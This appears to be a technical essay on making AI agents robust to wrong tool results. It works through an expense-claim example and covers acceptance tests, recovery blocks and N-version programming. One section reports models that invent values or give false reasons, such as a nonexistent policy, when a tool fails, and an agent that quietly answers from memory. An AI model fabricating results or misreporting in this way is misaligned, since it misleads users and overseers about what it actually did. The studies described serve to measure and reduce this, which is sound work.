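The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools can be wrong. Sun and colleagues added a two-sentence disclaimer to the calculator problems, asking the model to verify the result. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the disclaimer raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%.

Kraishan tried a similar instruction in longer tasks and found no effect. An extra line in the prompt told the agent to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. Across all faults, the share that the agent noticed changed by less than three percentage points, and for wrong values it fell from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested the line only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. He suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent has to notice an error in the middle of a task than when it is asked to judge a single result.

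But a warning can work in the middle of a task. Zhu and colleagues warned agents in the prompt that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover. When tools temporarily returned wrong values, this prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 5.8% to 27.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6.8% to 43.3%. The results may differ from Kraishan's because this prompt explained what to do about a failure, while Kraishan's line only asked for a check. But the models and tasks also differed, so these experiments can't confirm that explanation.

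Zhang, Lin and colleagues went further with a State Checker, an extra step that required the model, before using any tool result, to consider whether the result was trustworthy and needed verification. They tested it at 81 of RITE's points with Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. All three models noticed more errors and refetched more values, and GLM-5.2's refetching rate more than tripled. Success rose much less, and it did not rise for Claude Opus 4.8.

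The increase in noticing may come partly from the definition, since an agent counts as having noticed an error only if it acts on it, and the State Checker encourages such actions. The modest gains in success are more informative because they fit the earlier finding that agents often mishandle a corrected value after obtaining it.

Warnings also led smaller models to reject many correct results when Sun and colleagues asked models to accept or reject the calculator's output. An expense agent with that tendency would question 264.00 as well as 261.60, and might make extra calls or take up an employee's time over amounts that were right. Kraishan's line did not increase false alarms, but it did not help agents notice errors either.

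### Admitting a failure or inventing a result

Sometimes an agent can't get a value it needs, and the best it can do is say so. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues tested whether models do this. Each question asked for a value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional account, and the tool never returned anything usable, however often the model called it. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model presented a value without a warning, or declined to answer but gave a false reason, such as a policy that did not exist.

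The main tests prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Overall, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest, but the rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Error status (server error or timeout) | 0.0% |
| Success status, value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Success status, unreadable characters | 23.3% |
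| Success status, outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success status, needed field missing | 14.0% |
| Success status, no data | 8.1% |
| Success status, reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Under the scoring behind the highest figures, a model counted as fabricating even if it only repeated the placeholder and told the user that the balance was "[REDACTED]". Such an answer is unhelpful, but it would mislead a user much less than an invented balance of $4,182.30. The rates therefore do not show how often the model made up a believable number.

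An agent can also replace a missing result with its own knowledge. In one run by Iannillo and colleagues, an agent with a unit-conversion tool never called it and did every conversion from memory. The judge gave it 9.8 out of ten for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for tool use. Such runs were about as common without faults (21 of 450) as with them (27 of 450), so tool failures were not the main cause. Conversion factors do not change, so that agent could rely on memory. An expense agent that recalled an exchange rate instead of looking it up would be using an old rate from its training data, and the employee might never know.

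Sethi and colleagues found that none of the standard prompts in nine agent frameworks specified what a model should do when a tool fails. They then added an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer, and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Prompts that only told the model to verify the result lowered the rate less, to 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues think the status line worked better because it gives the model a permitted alternative to answering.

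Ordinary software can also read the line, so the expense system could hold back any claim marked "FAILED". But every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment does not show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result. It also does not address an amount like 261.60, which a model could mistakenly mark "OK".

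## Can an acceptance test catch a wrong answer that looks right?

A developer who does not want to rely on the model's judgement can have ordinary code check each result before the model reads it. This check is an acceptance test if it decides whether to use a result without having the right answer for comparison. For the hotel bill of 240 euros, a test might accept any amount from 240 to 288 dollars, because a euro has recently been worth between 1.00 and 1.20 dollars. This test rejects 26400 and accepts the correct 264.00, but it also accepts the incorrect 261.60. How useful an acceptance test is depends on which wrong results it accepts and how many good ones it rejects.

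### Recovery blocks

In 1975, Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, introduced a method built around acceptance tests. He wrote in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted as Randell, 1978) that it was meant to cope with "residual design inadequacies" as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. A mistake such as dividing by the exchange rate is a design fault of this kind, and a second copy of the same program would repeat it.

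Randell's *recovery block* combines one test with several different versions of a program for the same job. In the notation that Melliar-Smith (1983) uses in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, a block for the hotel bill could look like this:

```
ensure   amount is between 240 and 288 dollars
by       convert with the live-rate tool
else by  convert with the stored-rate tool
else     error
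```

The block works as follows:

1. The system saves the program's state. To avoid copying everything, it saves the old value of each variable just before a version first changes it.
2. The program runs the first version.
3. It applies the acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the program continues and ignores the other versions.
4. If the result fails, or the version crashes or runs out of time, the system restores the saved state. The program then runs the next version and applies the same test.
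5. If no version passes, the whole block fails, and any larger block around it restores its own saved state and tries its own next version.

Suppose the live-rate tool returns 26400. The test rejects it, the system restores the state, and the stored-rate tool returns 261.60, which passes. The block has prevented a much larger error, but the amount it delivers is still wrong.

Melliar-Smith explains that an acceptance test doesn't have to establish that a result is correct, and that the designer decides how strict to make it. His example is a program that sorts a list. The test checks that the new list is in order and has the same sum as the old one, which takes less work than checking that it contains the same items. If the program receives 6, 1, 5 and returns 2, 4, 6, the result passes because it is in order and both lists add up to 12.

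All the versions share one test. If some of them provide a degraded service, the test can only be as strict as the weakest version allows, as Shrivastava and Akinpelu point out in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*. A test that requires today's rate would always reject the stored-rate tool. They suggest adding a stricter check inside the first version. The live-rate tool would then have to use today's rate, while the shared test would still accept yesterday's.

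### When the tool has already acted

Step 4 fails if a tool has acted on the outside world, because the system can restore only the state it controls. Suppose the tool in the block converts the amount and also files the claim. It files a claim for 26400 dollars, and the test rejects the result. The system restores the program's variables, but the claim is still in the accounts system. The next version then files a claim for 264.00, and the employee has two claims for one bill.

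Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, describe recovery blocks as a strategy for isolated processes. When processes interact without coordinating their recovery, one error can trigger what Randell and Xu call the domino effect, in which the processes lose all ability to recover. For instance, if a payment agent has already acted on the wrong claim, it must be restored along with the expense agent and any program that used the payment agent's output.

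The simplest remedy is to separate the calculation from the action. The agent converts the amount, and it files the claim only after the software has tested the result. If a tool has to act before anyone can test the result, the developer needs a compensating action, such as cancelling the claim. But a cancellation is another tool call that can fail, and it does not recall an email or recover a payment.

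Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, make a similar distinction. It is often safe to retry or substitute tools that only read data. For purchases, account changes and other irreversible actions, they recommend stronger verification and possibly a person's confirmation. Melliar-Smith argues that a test of an action must confirm both that the right items have changed and that no others have, so a test of the filing tool should check the employee's other claims as well as the new one.

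### Seven kinds of test

Suppose the supplier of the currency tool adds the exchange rate, its date and its source to each result. The developer could then use any of these tests:

- A *format* test checks that the amount is a number and the currency code is "USD". It rejects "two hundred and sixty-four" but misses every wrong number.
- A *range* test accepts 240 to 288 dollars. It misses any wrong rate between 1.00 and 1.20.
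- A *consistency* test compares fields in the same result: 240 times the stated rate must equal the amount. It misses a wrong rate that the tool has applied correctly.
- A *reversal* test converts the dollars back and expects 240 euros. It misses errors that cancel out. If the tool divides in both directions where it should multiply, it turns 240 euros into 218.18 dollars and 218.18 dollars back into 240 euros.
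- A *conservation* test checks that nothing has appeared or disappeared. If the bill lists 200 euros for the room and 40 for breakfast, the euro amounts in the result must still add up to 240. The test catches a missing breakfast but misses a wrong rate.
- A *freshness* test requires today's date on the rate. It misses mistakes in the calculation, and an old rate with a new date.
- A *source* test requires a rate from the bank that the accounts department has chosen. It misses everything that goes wrong after the bank has published the rate.

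The table applies the tests to four wrong results for the hotel bill, assuming that the stated rate, date and source are true.

| Test | 26400 (counts in cents) | 218.18 (divides) | 252.00 (old built-in rate) | 261.60 (yesterday's rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Range | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Consistency | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
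| Reversal | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Conservation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Freshness | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Source | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |

The range and freshness tests together catch all four. But if the tool reads the bank's page too early and puts today's date on yesterday's rate, 261.60 passes all seven tests. To catch this error, the developer needs evidence that does not come from the tool, such as a card statement. Hecht's general requirement in *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications* is that error detection should depend as little as possible on the software it protects. A range test that takes its limits from the tool's stored rate would violate this requirement and accept any stale amount.

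A test can also accept a wrong answer if the developer misunderstands the task. If company policy requires the card issuer's rate but the developer believes it requires the bank's, the tool will return the wrong amount and the test will accept it. Melliar-Smith notes that testing, formal proof and fault tolerance all assume a correct specification, so using all three does not protect against an incorrect specification.

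### Testing one answer against another

Sometimes a developer doesn't know the right answer but knows how the answers to two calls should relate. Software testers call this a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output must change when the input changes in a certain way. Reversal is one example, and the table gives others.

| Relation | Answers that violate it | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
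| Twice the amount gives twice the result | 240 euros gives 267.00 dollars, 480 euros gives 531.00 | The tool adds a hidden fee of 3 dollars |
| A conversion through pounds gives the same result as a direct one | Direct: 261.60 dollars; through pounds: 264.00 | Only the euro–dollar rate is old |
| Twelve monthly searches find as many claims as one search of the whole year | Monthly: 73 claims; yearly: 50 | The tool cuts long lists off at 50 |
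| If the travel policy allows a bill of 280 dollars, it also allows one of 250 | 280: yes; 250: no | A model has misread the policy |

The last two rows are useful because a range test would not help there. You can notice the contradiction without knowing how many claims exist or what the policy's limit is.

But a tool can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. If the tool multiplies every amount *x* by the same rate *r*, doubling the amount always doubles the result, since *r* × 2*x* = 2 × *rx*. This is true whether *r* is 1.10, 1.09 or 50, so testing the doubling relation cannot expose a wrong rate. Testing the conversion through pounds can, but not if all the stored rates are from yesterday and agree with each other.

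A violation also does not show which answer is wrong. A live rate may change between two calls, so the test needs some tolerance. The extra calls take time and cost money. They are safe for a currency lookup, but a developer should not file two claims to check whether the second is twice the first.

### From wrong answers to missing ones

Cristian observes that a check can change a failure's class as the failure passes from one layer of a system to the next. Suppose interference on a cable changes two bits of a message, which is a value failure of the cable. If the next layer uses an error-detecting code, it can detect and discard the damaged message, so the failure reaches the layer above as an omission. An omission is easier to handle because the receiver can request the message again without checking its content.

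A developer can do something similar with a *wrapper*, a small program between the agent and the tool. The wrapper applies the acceptance tests and replaces any implausible result with an explicit error. If the currency tool returns 26400, the agent receives `isError: true` and a message that the amount failed a range test. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, the wrapper turns an unsignalled content failure into a signalled one. An explicit error is better than an omission because the agent does not have to wait for a timeout.

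Experiments with failing tools suggest that converting wrong values into explicit errors helps. In ToolMaze, for instance, agents recovered much more often from explicit errors than from wrong values, although the difference was smaller for permanent failures. A wrapper doesn't correct the amount, so if the tool always returns amounts in cents, the wrapper will reject every result until somebody repairs the tool.

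The developer must also decide whether to show the agent the rejected value. In a recovery block, the next version gets no information about the failed attempt. A wrapper that likewise withholds 26400 prevents the model from copying it into the claim. But seeing the value might help the model recognise that the amount is in cents or that the rejection was a false alarm. A reasonable compromise is to give the model the reason for the rejection and log the value for the developer.

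The comparison with damaged messages is imperfect, because an error-detecting code works well only when the sender adds redundant information for the receiver to check, and a currency result may contain only the amount. A wrapped tool therefore still returns some wrong values, so the developer cannot assume that all its remaining failures are explicit.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose the currency tool returns 1,000 results, and 50 of them are wrong but valid. An acceptance test catches 80% of the wrong results and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

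| | Test rejects | Test accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good results | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Wrong results fall from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865) of those the agent uses. But only 40 of the 135 rejected results, or 30%, are wrong. An agent that treats every rejection as proof of a broken tool will be mistaken more than twice as often as it is right.

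Let *W* be the average harm when the agent uses a wrong result, and *H* the average cost of handling a rejection, for example by asking a clerk to look up the rate. If the clerk always finds the right amount, the total loss is 50*W* without the test and 10*W* + 135*H* with it. The test is therefore worth using if 40*W* is greater than 135*H*, that is, if *W* is more than about 3.4 times *H*.

If the clerk's time costs 2 dollars per rejection, a wrong result must do at least 6.75 dollars of harm on average for the test to be worth using. A test that catches only stale rates like 1.09 is not worth using on the hotel bill, where the error is 2.40 dollars. If the company would otherwise have paid 26,400 dollars because of a wrong result, catching it covers the cost of about 13,000 rejections.

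The threshold depends strongly on how common wrong results are. The next table keeps the 80% coverage and varies the other two rates.

| Wrong results per 1,000 calls | Good results rejected | Average number of rejections | Share of rejections that are right | *W* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 135 | 30% | 3.4 × *H* |
| 50 | 1% | 49.5 | 81% | 1.2 × *H* |
| 5 | 10% | 103.5 | 4% | 26 × *H* |
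| 5 | 1% | 14 | 29% | 3.5 × *H* |

False alarms also become more likely over a long task. If an agent makes 20 calls that all return good results, and the test wrongly rejects each result with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If that probability is 1%, the chance is 18%. Frequent false alarms are easier to tolerate when the agent can respond to each with little effort, such as by calling a read-only tool again, but a second call won't help if the tool repeats the same wrong value.

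The developer can find the false-alarm rate by reviewing the rejected results in a log. As Melliar-Smith notes, wrong results that pass are much harder to find. To estimate the test's coverage, the developer has to check a sample of accepted results against the bank's published rates, or give the test deliberate errors for which the correct answers are known.

Melliar-Smith's calculation shows why coverage matters. Let *f* be the small probability that a version produces an error, and *g* the probability that the test misses it. If all errors are independent, the recovery block returns a wrong result with a probability of about *fg*. Here that is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, which matches the 10 missed errors in 1,000 calls. Adding versions beyond the second hardly changes this probability, so improving the test does more good than adding a third version.

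Missed errors can build up when blocks contain other blocks. If each version relies on *M* inner blocks, and each inner block delivers a wrong result with probability *E*, the outer block delivers one with a probability of about *g*(*f* + *ME*). If an agent delegates work to six other agents, and each of those delegates to six more, *M* is 6. With *g* at 0.2, *gM* is 1.2, and the probability of a wrong result grows at every level despite the tests. If better tests lower *g* to 0.05, *gM* is 0.3 and the probability levels off.

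### Bounded errors

An acceptance test that lets some wrong values through can still limit how wrong they are. Prata, Rela and colleagues base a failure model on this observation in *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*. A *fail-bounded* system produces a correct output, stops producing output, or produces a wrong output whose error stays within a limit set by its acceptance tests. The model lies between fail-silent failure, where the permitted error is zero, and arbitrary (Byzantine) failure, where the error can have any size.

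Prata and colleagues tested the idea by flipping single bits in a computer while it multiplied two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The program first added a row and a column of sums to the matrices. If the multiplication is correct, the extra row and column of the result still contain the sums of its other entries. The test allowed differences of up to 10⁻⁸, because computers round decimal numbers and a smaller tolerance caused false alarms.

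| Program | Faults injected | Wrong beyond the tolerance | Wrong within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 2,809 | 25.9% | 4.6% |
| Test of the sums | 8,645 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Test of the sums, with extra protection | 9,768 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

The 1.8% came from two gaps around the test. Some faults damaged the data before the program calculated the sums or after it checked them. Others made the program skip the test and write out the result anyway. Prata and colleagues closed the first gap with a checksum that stays with the data from input to output. To close the second, they had the program run the test twice and build up a number as it did so, which the recipient could inspect to confirm that the test had run.

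Agents have the same two gaps. Even if 264.00 passes the test, the model may write 246.00 into the claim, so the expense system should test the amount in the claim itself. The model may also skip the test if it is left to decide when to run it. To prevent this, the developer can put the test in ordinary code and have the expense system refuse any claim without a mark that only this code can add.

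Suppose the wrapper has yesterday's rate of 1.09 from an independent source and accepts amounts within 2% of 261.60 dollars, or from 256.37 to 266.83 dollars. If the correct amount is 264.00 dollars, the largest possible undetected error is 7.63 dollars, of which 5.23 comes from the tolerance and 2.40 from the old reference rate. The test still accepts the wrong amount of 261.60 dollars, but it prevents the agent from filing a claim for 26,400 dollars. It also rejects correct amounts on any day when the rate moves by more than 2%.

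Prata and colleagues argue that fail-bounded behaviour suits control systems, such as one that regulates a furnace, because the controller corrects small errors as it would any other disturbance. Nothing corrects small errors in expense claims this way. If the tool underpays 1,000 claims by 2.40 dollars each, employees lose 2,400 dollars in total, although every error is within the bound.

Some outputs have no useful measure of how far a wrong answer is from the right one, such as an expense category that should be "lodging" but is "meals". Prata and colleagues suggest relying on safety rules in such cases. For example, traffic lights may change in an unusual order as long as two crossing lanes never have a green light together. Similarly, an expense system could accept a wrong category but reject any payment above the employee's limit.

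### Verifiers and model judges

Babu and Agrawal built acceptance tests into an *orchestrator*, the software that coordinates an agent's tool calls. The orchestrator looks for signs of failure, infers a likely cause and chooses a response, such as repairing the arguments or fetching newer evidence. A *verifier* then decides whether to accept the outcome. It can check a result's form and completeness, and whether the retrieved evidence supports the result.

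They tested the orchestrator on 100 artificial tasks with simulated tools. Most of the experiments used seven kinds of detectable fault, including timeouts, missing fields and contradictory evidence. In these experiments, the orchestrator completed 99.3% of runs with or without the verifier. The verifier was decisive in a separate experiment that replaced correct tool results with wrong but plausible ones.

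| Orchestrator | Wrong answers that went undetected | Tasks completed correctly | Average calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without verifier | 17.6% | 82.4% | 1.74 |
| With verifier | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.12 |

Four simpler designs without a verifier let through 13.2% to 15.5%. The verifier seems to have raised few false alarms, if any. It ran an average of 1.14 times per task, and 13.9% of tasks involved a recovery, which is consistent with it checking each task once and then again after each recovery.

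An acceptance test for a real tool is unlikely to catch every error without rejecting any good results. Babu and Agrawal limit their result to the error templates they used. Their simulated tools had known correct answers, and a verifier can score perfectly if it has evidence that separates every right value from every wrong one. For 261.60 without a date, that evidence may not exist.

The verifier added 138 calls per 100 tasks, or about eight for each undetected error it prevented. Because it runs on every task, it would add well over 100 calls per prevented error if only one task in 100 contained a wrong value. In a smaller trial with a live model and 30 runs per condition, the system detected failures in 14 runs with the verifier and 6 without it. It completed the task in all 30 runs with the verifier, compared with 29 without it.

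A language model can also serve as the acceptance test. This is attractive for free text, where a developer cannot easily write a range or reversal test but a model can recognise an oddity such as "blockchain" in a football fan's profile. There is still little evidence on how well models judge tool results. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, larger models rejected most of the altered calculator results, but smaller models, once warned, also rejected many correct ones. The State Checker raised agents' success only modestly.

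RITE gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a model judge could raise. Its automatic judge accepted only 69 of 100 final answers, so it must have rejected at least 20 (22%) of the 89 that most of the human judges accepted. Some of those rejections may have been justified, and the judge was assessing agents' answers rather than tool results. But a judge that rejected 22% of the 950 good currency results in the earlier example would raise 209 false alarms.

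Before using a model judge, a developer should therefore measure it like any other test, on a mix of correct results and planted errors from the tool's fault model. The planted errors should include small ones like 261.60, and the judge should get only the evidence it will have in use. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both use the same model.

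## Does a second, differently built tool help?

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent adds little protection, and a second copy of a tool repeats every programming mistake in the first. A developer could instead send the hotel bill to a currency tool from another supplier and compare the amounts. If one tool returns 264.00 dollars and the other 261.60, at least one of them is wrong, and the agent can detect this even without a date or a card statement. If both return 261.60, both could still be wrong. The value of a second tool therefore depends on how often the two are wrong together.

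### N-version programming

In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis described *N-version programming*, in which N teams independently write a program from the same specification. The system runs every program on each input, and a *voter* compares the outputs. This comparison replaces the acceptance test needed by a recovery block, which runs one version at a time.

As with replicas of one program, a majority vote needs three versions. With only two, the system can detect a disagreement but can't settle it, so it needs a safe response. Knight and Leveson give two examples from the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The system that moved the slats and flaps on an Airbus A310's wings disconnected itself if the results of its two programs differed by too much, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs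 disagreed. An expense agent whose two tools disagree could hold the claim and ask a clerk.

If two tools are each wrong on 1% of requests and fail independently, both will be wrong on only one request in 10,000. Some supporters of the method therefore argued that each version could be less reliable than a program that had to work alone. According to Knight and Leveson, one even suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

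### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published their test of the independence assumption in 1986. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar reflections, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other.

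Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared. Finally, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure if a program crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

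The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But their failures often coincided:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual programs' failure rates that, if the programs had failed independently, their failures would have coincided on about 127 inputs. They actually coincided on almost ten times as many. In Knight and Leveson's statistical test, the difference was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

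Some pairs were much worse than the average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs altogether, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to particular mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought neither mistake came from the specification. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs.

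Even so, voting would have helped. The published failure counts are detailed enough to calculate how every pair and trio of the 27 programs would have performed.

| System | Average failures per million inputs | Prediction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | – |
| Two versions, both wrong | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three versions, at least two wrong | 37 | 1.1 |

An average trio thus failed about 19 times less often than an average single program, but over 30 times more often than it would have if the programs had failed independently. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so a developer cannot assume that a particular trio's vote will be more reliable than a particular good tool.

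The pattern seems to extend beyond students in the 1980s. According to Shape of Code, when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents in 2026, failures again coincided far more often than expected by chance.

### The criticisms and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

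The critics blamed a casual programming process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. In one of Kelly's own experiments, the average failure rate was 27%, although his inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

Avižienis and Lyu also objected that a six-page specification left little room for programs to differ. They preferred their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used a 64-page specification of flight-control software. Knight and Leveson answered that their specification was short because it described only what the program should do. The UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike.

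A vote fails when programs are wrong on the same input, whatever the cause. The critics claimed that the UCLA experiment had produced different results, since only one of the 82 faults found before acceptance appeared identically in two programs, but the UCLA papers did not report how often programs failed on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's programs, faults in apparently unrelated parts of the code often caused such shared failures. A later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, whose team included Kelly, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

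Joseph's objection to the definition of failure is more relevant to agents. If most versions are wrong but disagree, the voter has no majority and delivers no wrong answer, so Joseph would not count this as a failure. Knight and Leveson respond that a system that delivers nothing has also failed, because otherwise a program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. That is a good answer for a missile defence system, which has to decide at once, but an expense claim can wait for a clerk. If one currency tool wrongly returns 218.18 and the other wrongly returns 261.60, the disagreement stops the agent from filing either amount. For an expense agent, the rate at which two tools fail together is therefore an upper limit on the rate at which wrong amounts pass the comparison.

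The reply defends the main finding well, but the finding is narrow. Knight and Leveson concluded that failures were not independent for one small program, and they said explicitly that the result might not extend to others. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Years later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described the correlation of faults as debatable. However, there is a mathematical reason to expect shared failures in most programs.

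### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from the observation that some inputs are harder than others. They imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a specification, and define θ(*x*) as the share of those programs that fail on input *x*. For currency tools, *x* would be a request on a particular day, and θ(*x*) the share of possible tools that get it wrong. The result then takes three steps:

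1. Choose two tools at random, without letting the choice of one influence the other. On a given request *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. The request also varies. Averaged over all requests, the probability that both fail is E[θ²], where E stands for the average.
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between requests, is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

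Pr(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The term E[θ]² is the probability that both tools fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every request that occurs is equally hard. Otherwise, even if the two suppliers had no contact, their tools will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 90% of requests are easy and 10% are hard, perhaps because they involve a rare currency or fall on the morning after the clocks change.

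| Requests | Share | θ | θ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.039 | 0.0091 |

Independence predicts that both tools fail on 0.039², or 0.0015, of requests. The true value is 0.0091, about six times as high.

When the first tool fails, the request is probably hard, because hard requests cause 77% of the failures (0.030 out of 0.039) despite making up only 10% of the total. The chance that the second tool fails too therefore rises from 3.9% to 23%.

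The comparison works like an acceptance test, so the developer can judge it the same way. It catches at least 77% of the first tool's errors, but it would catch at least 96% if the tools failed independently. It also raises false alarms on about 3% of requests, where the first tool is right and the second is wrong. With a third tool and a majority vote, at least two tools are wrong on 2.2% of requests. This is better than the 3.9% for a single tool, but much worse than the 0.4% expected if the tools failed independently.

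If θ(*x*) is above one half, most tools are wrong on that request, so adding tools to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely. Suppose 60% of all currency tools use yesterday's rate on the morning after the clocks change. A single tool then has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three has a 65% chance, and a majority of five has a 68% chance. Eckhardt and Lee show that a system can improve as versions are added and then get worse again, if most versions fail on a few of the inputs.

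They also calculated how many versions a system would need if the versions shared failures and the system could fail on no more than one input in a billion. With an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, and versions that each fail on two inputs in 10,000, it would need 17. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough.

The model describes the average over all pairs of tools, so it cannot supply a failure rate for a particular pair. Two actual tools may happen never to fail on the same request. To estimate θ for one request, a developer would need to try it on many independently built tools. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to measure how often two versions fail together and cannot work it out from how each performs alone.

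### Tools with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population, so what is hard for one team is on average hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They let teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, and give each method its own difficulty function. If θ_A and θ_B are the functions for methods A and B,

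Pr(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two tools can fail together even less often than independent ones would.

Suppose both tools have the failure rates from the last example, but the second tool's hard 10% are different requests. On 80% of requests, both tools fail with a probability of 0.01. On the other 20%, one fails with a probability of 0.3 and the other with 0.01. The joint probability is

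0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.00068

or about 0.0007, which is less than half the independent prediction of 0.0015. The next table varies how many of the hard requests the tools share.

| Share of the first tool's hard requests that are also hard for the second | Both tools fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0091 | 6 times as often |
| Half | 0.0049 | 3.2 times as often |
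| One in ten | 0.0015 | Equally often |
| None | 0.0007 | 0.45 times as often |

The two tools fail together less often than independent tools would only if they share fewer than one in ten of their hard requests, which is fewer than they would share by chance. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real system. They report that the covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data, and negative only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. But the table also shows that a second tool can be useful without meeting this condition, since sharing half of the hard requests instead of all of them nearly halves the joint failures.

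A developer choosing a second tool could look for one that tends to fail under different conditions from the first. If the first tool refreshes its rate at midnight, it is most likely to be wrong after a missed refresh. A tool that fetches the rate for every call is more likely to fail at busy times, so the two may complement each other. But if both get the rate from the same bank, any mistake in that rate will affect both.

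A very different tool can be a bad choice if it is also unreliable. Suppose a candidate fails on 20% of the requests that are hard for the first tool and on 50% of the others. Its failure rate has a negative covariance with the first tool's, but the two fail together on 1.05% of requests, compared with 0.91% for a more reliable pair with identical weak points. Littlewood and colleagues warn that managers rarely have the figures to weigh difference against quality.

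### When correct tools disagree

A comparison can also fail when both tools are right, for example when live rates lead them to return 264.00 and 264.02. A tolerance of one dollar would allow this difference but still catch the one between 264.00 and 261.60.

Decisions that depend on such numbers are harder to compare. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) shows that if versions make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that the decisions will agree. Suppose bills above 264 dollars need a manager's approval. One tool uses a rate of 1.1, gets exactly 264 and reports that no approval is needed. The other uses 1.10002, gets 264.0048 and reports that approval is needed. The tools reach opposite decisions even though their amounts are the same to the cent, and a voter that receives only "yes" and "no"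 cannot tell this from a real failure.

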